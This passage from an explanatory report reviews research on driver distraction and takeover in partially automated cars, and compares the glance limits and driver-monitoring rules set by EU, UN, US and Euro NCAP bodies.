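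Drivers judged their own distraction poorly. They rated writing an email the most distracting of the three tasks and watching a video the least, but emailing did not significantly affect how they took over from the car in the bend.

Later in the drive, the car slowed down before its lane ended at roadworks. Four of the 11 drivers without a secondary task took over before the car asked them to, but very few of the others did. Reaction time can't measure this kind of readiness, because it is counted from the car's request.

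Mental load can weaken steering even when a driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel. In *Cognitive Load During Automation Affects Gaze Behaviours*, Wilkie, Mole and colleagues had 20 people rest their hands loosely on a simulator's wheel while the car drifted 2.5 metres towards the outside of a bend. They had to grip the wheel at one tone and steer back to the centre at another, two seconds later. On some runs, they also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of spoken letters.

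Drivers corrected less of the drift while listening. To check whether this was because they looked elsewhere, the researchers had them keep their eyes on a point on the road ahead in some runs. Listening had about the same effect in those runs.

The drivers also steered more smoothly when they were listening, because they were not correcting enough. Researchers often treat smooth steering as a sign of a good takeover, but a measure of takeover quality needs to account for what the situation required.

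### When the hazard matters more than the task

The type of hazard can affect a takeover more than a conversation or a memory task does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator at Villanova University in the United States. A voice asked the drivers to take over, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped or because a crashed vehicle was blocking the left lane. Before the request, they had no task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. Each driver experienced all six combinations.

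The researchers measured the time from the driver's first control input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. With no task, drivers took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder on average for the pedestrian, at 3.3 metres per second squared compared with 2.1. The conversation and the memory task changed this time by less than a second with either hazard, and the researchers found no significant effect of either task.

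This duration starts when the driver first acts, so it leaves out any delay in noticing the request or deciding what to do and is not a reaction time. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once per second, so it could not have detected a delay of a tenth of a second like the one Hwang and colleagues found for spoken tasks. Even for the duration itself, the 95% intervals for each task's effect with the pedestrian extend to about two seconds or more in each direction.

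Part of the difference between responses to the two hazards came from the hazards themselves. A driver can change lanes to pass a crashed vehicle, but may have little choice but to slow down and wait for a pedestrian who is still moving, so a longer manoeuvre can be the safer one. The paper also labels the pedestrian as the first event and the crash as the second. If they always occurred in that order, practice may have shortened the second takeover.

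The broader finding is still believable, since heavy traffic also mattered far more than a phone conversation in Körber's experiment. A driver who is ready for a stopped car in plain view may not be ready for a pedestrian whose movements are hard to predict.

Measurements of the drivers' mental state were harder to interpret. Drivers rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task, and wrist sensors recorded fewer of the brief changes in skin conductance that usually accompany arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car with nothing else to do may be a strain, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. A monitoring system that treated low arousal as a sign of readiness or distraction could easily be wrong.

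Both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free, so the experiment can't show that typing, reading or searching a bag is harmless.

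## What glance limits do regulators and driver-monitoring systems set?

European and UN rules let drivers look away for 3.5 to 6 seconds before the car has to warn them, although crash research points to a limit of about two seconds. In the Austrian track test, the average look at the phone was long enough to trigger a warning in only one of the four phone conditions, and then just barely. Drivers who glance up briefly every few seconds may never trigger a warning, because the limits apply to each look separately.

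### Where the two-second limit comes from

The limit comes from a naturalistic study of manual driving. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer et al., 2006) used about a year of recordings from 100 cars in the Washington, DC, area to compare the moments around crashes and near-crashes with ordinary driving. Looking away from the road ahead for more than two seconds, for any reason, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

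Klauer and colleagues' two-second threshold applies to the total time that drivers looked away during a six-second window around the start of each event, so two looks of 1.2 seconds each would exceed it. Many people now cite it as a limit on a single look, including Mütze (2024) in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

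The risk does not jump at two seconds, and most of the events were near-crashes. The drivers were also controlling their own steering and speed. A partially automated car keeps its lane while the driver looks down, which could make a two-second glance safer than in manual driving, as long as the automation is working.

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used the limit in its guidelines for built-in screens and other in-car devices. In one of the tests, 24 people do a task on the device while driving a simulator manually. The task passes if at least 21 of them meet all three criteria:

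- their looks away from the road last no more than 2 seconds on average;
- no more than 15% of these looks last longer than 2 seconds;
- the looks add up to no more than 12 seconds for the whole task.

The 12-second limit comes from measurements of people tuning a car radio by hand. The total matters because a long task can consist entirely of short looks. For example, entering an address in ten looks of 1.5 seconds each meets the first two criteria but fails because the looks total 15 seconds.

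The guidelines are voluntary. They help designers decide which tasks a car should block while it is moving, but they don't require the car to monitor the driver.

### The European distraction warning

All new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU have needed a distraction warning system since 7 July 2026, and new models have needed one since July 2024, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. The technical requirements are in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the car must warn a driver who looks down for:

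- 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more;
- 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more.

Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in certain difficult conditions they have declared in advance. The timer runs at any speed, so a driver who has been looking down for four seconds at 45 km/h gets a warning as soon as the car reaches 50 km/h.

At the two track speeds, a car travels almost the same distance within these limits, 50 metres in 6 seconds at 30 km/h and 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h. But the 6-second limit applies until the car reaches 50 km/h, and at 49 km/h a car travels 82 metres in that time.

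Mütze argues that the limit should be shorter below 50 km/h, because drivers usually travel that slowly in built-up areas with pedestrians and cyclists. The objection is strong because a child can run into the road at any moment, and a driver who looks down for six seconds is more likely to miss the child than one who looks down briefly. Allowing the same distance per glance at every speed makes sense for fixed hazards such as junctions.

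The rule also covers only part of what drivers look at. The car has to detect looks at areas more than 30 degrees below eye level, excluding the windows and a margin around them. A phone 75 centimetres ahead of the driver's eyes has to be at least 43 centimetres below eye level to count. The rule therefore covers a phone in the lap, but may not cover one that the driver holds up beside the steering wheel. Mütze criticises the rule for missing many looks at the dashboard, where drivers often mount phones and cars have their touchscreens.

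Drivers can switch the warning off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, which appears in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### Eyes-on and hands-on requests under partial automation

Carmakers may let the European distraction warning switch off automatically while a partial automation system with suitable driver monitoring is on. With such a system on, a car approved under UN Regulation No 171 and travelling above 10 km/h must ask drivers to look back at the road once they have looked away from everything relevant to driving for five seconds. The regulation's original text does not count the dashboard as relevant.

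If the driver keeps looking away, the car has to respond in stages. The table shows the latest time for each.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 42 m | 69 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 67 m | 111 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control | 108 m | 181 m |
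| 18 s | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 150 m | 250 m |

If a car needs to make more than one such stop, the driver must lose access to the system for the rest of the trip.

At 50 km/h or more, switching on partial automation can therefore extend the time a driver may look away from the road from 3.5 to 5 seconds, even though automation tends to make drivers look away for longer. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it shortens the limit from 6 seconds to 5. Mütze traced the 5 seconds to the EU rule's 3.5-second limit plus its 1.5-second allowance for difficult conditions, which would mean that the allowance now applies in normal conditions too. He called for a limit of 3.5 seconds or, preferably, 2 seconds.

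The car must also ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. The older UN Regulation No 79 allowed 15 seconds before the first warning and up to a minute before the system switched off, according to Mütze, and it did not require the car to check where the driver was looking.

The first series of amendments to UN Regulation No 171 let some systems skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In June 2026, the UN forum adopted the second series, which delegates had endorsed in January. It strengthens driver monitoring and lets cars start more manoeuvres by themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

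According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a May 2026 draft supplement to the first series would limit looks at the dashboard to three seconds. It would also use the two-second limit in a new way, by barring the car from starting a manoeuvre if the driver has been disengaged for longer than that. The working party sent the draft to a vote planned for November 2026.

Some countries have questioned the changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that during the talks in January 2026, China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to full automation.

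Regulation No 171 does not apply in the United States, where the federal government relies more on acting after problems occur. Manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls, as ETSC noted in January 2026. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation concerns how the car drives and does not set a glance limit.

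### Would the track-test drivers have got a warning?

Most of the average looks at the phone in the Austrian test were within the European and UN limits.

| Task and speed | Average look at the phone | EU limit | UN limit | Looks over the EU limit | Looks over the UN limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours, 30 km/h | 4.4 s | 6 s | 5 s | 19% | 31% |
| Typing backwards, 30 km/h | 4.8 s | 6 s | 5 s | 24% | 37% |
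| Naming colours, 50 km/h | 2.1 s | 3.5 s | 5 s | 10% | 2% |
| Typing backwards, 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 5 s | 41% | 17% |

Only the average glance while typing at 50 km/h, at 3.54 seconds, exceeds either limit, and the 0.04-second excess is too small to matter in practice. At 49 km/h, the same glance would be well within the limit.

Individual looks can exceed a limit even when the average does not, and the last two columns estimate how many would. The estimates are based on an assumed log-normal distribution with a spread (σ) of 0.5, about the same as in the Swedish study of everyday driving. The looks on the track may have varied more or less.

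On this assumption, about two of the roughly six looks a driver makes in half a minute of typing at 30 km/h would trigger a UN eyes-on request. Most drivers who typed for a long time would eventually get one. But drivers naming colours at 50 km/h would get one only about every two minutes, despite looking at the phone about two-thirds of the time.

Drivers searching the bag would rarely trigger a gaze warning, since they mostly watched the road. If they had both hands off the wheel, the system would have to ask them within ten seconds to put their hands back on it.

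### Why brief looks up can prevent a warning

Under Regulation No 171, looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again. The necessary time depends on the situation, but carmakers decide how much longer than this minimum it should be. Under the EU rule, carmakers also decide how short a glance up must be for the timer to ignore it, with a minimum threshold of 0.05 seconds.

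Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 4.5 seconds, glances at the road for 0.3 seconds and looks down again. In a car that uses the UN minimum, this driver could go on indefinitely without an eyes-on request. The share of time on the road would be:

0.3 / (4.5 + 0.3) ≈ 6%

At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 63 metres during each look at the phone. The drivers in the Austrian phone tasks looked up for 0.7 to 1.1 seconds on average, which is easily long enough to restart such a timer.

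Regulation No 171 requires carmakers to address repeated short glances away from the road. Carmakers could require the driver to look at the road for longer before the timer restarts, or they could issue a warning immediately. But the original text sets no number for this, so two approved cars could treat the same driver very differently.

A limit on total time closes much of this gap. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, introduced one in its 2023 criteria for driver monitoring. To earn full credit, a car has to detect both a single look away of three seconds and repeated looks away that add up to ten seconds within half a minute. These criteria affect a car's rating but not whether a manufacturer may sell it.

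If a driver alternates between 1.5 seconds on the phone and 0.5 seconds on the road, no single look exceeds two seconds, so neither the EU nor the UN timer would run out. The driver would reach the ten-second total after about 13 seconds, during the seventh look at the phone. A limit on total time also comes closer to what Klauer and colleagues measured.

### What a wheel sensor and a camera detect

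A wheel sensor detects either the touch of a hand or small turning forces on the wheel. A cabin camera estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, but both systems miss some secondary tasks.

| Task | Wheel sensor | Cabin camera |
|---|---|---|
| Visual: reading a fixed screen | Misses it if a hand stays on the wheel | Detects long looks, if the screen is in an area that counts |
| Manual: searching a bag by touch | Detects it only if both hands leave the wheel | Usually misses it, because the eyes stay on the road |
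| Visual-manual: typing on a phone | Misses one-handed typing | Detects long looks down, but may miss a phone held near the windscreen |

A driver who types with one thumb and rests the other hand on the wheel can satisfy a wheel sensor for an entire trip. Some wheel sensors are also easy to trick with a weight, as Mütze points out. Cameras are better suited to detecting phone use, but they can't show whether a driver looking ahead is thinking about the road.

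Regulation No 171 requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. With both sensors, a car can detect typing and some bag searches, but a driver who searches with one hand while watching the road still registers as attentive on both. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gives high-level guidance on monitoring drivers in hands-on and hands-off Level 2 systems.

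Detecting distraction also helps little if the driver doesn't notice the warning. In *Gaze-contingent interfaces*, Addi (2022) tested a silent hands-on message with 16 Mercedes-Benz employees in a mock-up of a car. They did memory tasks on the central screen while a video of motorway driving played in front of them. One version always showed the message on the screen behind the steering wheel, and the other showed it on whichever of the two screens the participant was looking at.

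Participants noticed the message 79% sooner when it appeared where they were looking, but they seemed to do worse on the memory tasks. They knew the messages were coming and that their main job was to respond, so ordinary drivers might take longer to notice either version. Regulation No 171 requires a sound or vibration with the first eyes-on request, unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the message, but the first hands-on request can be purely visual.

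### Should the limit depend on traffic?

A fixed limit that suits an empty, straight road lets drivers look away for too long beside a school. A limit strict enough for the school causes unnecessary warnings on the empty road, and drivers may learn to ignore a system that often warns them for no obvious reason.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested an alternative with 91 students in a simple driving simulator. All did a memory task on a separate laptop during a drive of less than three minutes. Some supervised a Level 2 system, while others drove manually with automation that took over only when they were distracted.

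One version of this backup took over whenever the driver had looked away for three seconds. The researchers had intended a shorter limit, but a technical fault lengthened it. The other version took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or had something in its path. The second version made fewer unnecessary interventions, with no measurable loss of safety, and participants preferred it.

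The result supports using traffic as well as gaze, but the experiment tested a backup for manual driving, not warnings for a Level 2 driver. Its simulated sensors also checked a fixed distance ahead, about 100 metres for collisions. A real car may fail to detect a pedestrian, and an adaptive system that relied on the same sensors would then treat the road as empty and allow its longest glances away when the driver most needed to look up.

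In December 2025, a user asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about texting while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving (Fortune, 2025). Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Jalopnik, *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*, 2025). He did not say how long drivers could look away or what kind of traffic would make texting acceptable.

The reply did not change the driver's duty. Texting at the wheel is illegal in all but one US state, whatever technology the car has, according to Jalopnik. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) points out that Tesla did not accept liability for drivers who text. In November 2026, the fine print of a Tesla advert featuring a 93-year-old driver still said that the driver must watch the road, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*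 (2026). Drivers can easily get the opposite impression if the car doesn't warn them when they text.

Adaptive limits are also harder to test. For the EU rule, a test driver looks at set points in the car, such as the left knee or the gear shifter, and checks whether the warning comes in time. The rule lists 14 zones for these points and two speed bands, which makes 28 combinations. Testing each combination at three levels of traffic and on three types of road would raise that to 252, and real traffic varies in many more ways.

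Variable warning times are also harder to explain. A driver who gets a warning after two seconds on one street and five on the next may think the system is faulty. But Tesla drivers in the month-long trial seem to have learned how long they could ignore a predictable reminder, which would be harder if the timing varied.

Carmakers can combine the two approaches. The EU and UN times are maximums, and the EU rule explicitly lets carmakers adapt warnings to road conditions, weather and the driver's earlier behaviour as long as they still meet the basic requirements. A car could therefore keep the fixed limit but warn sooner near a crossing or in dense traffic. If its sensors missed the crossing, the driver would still get the warning at the fixed limit, though five seconds may be too late.
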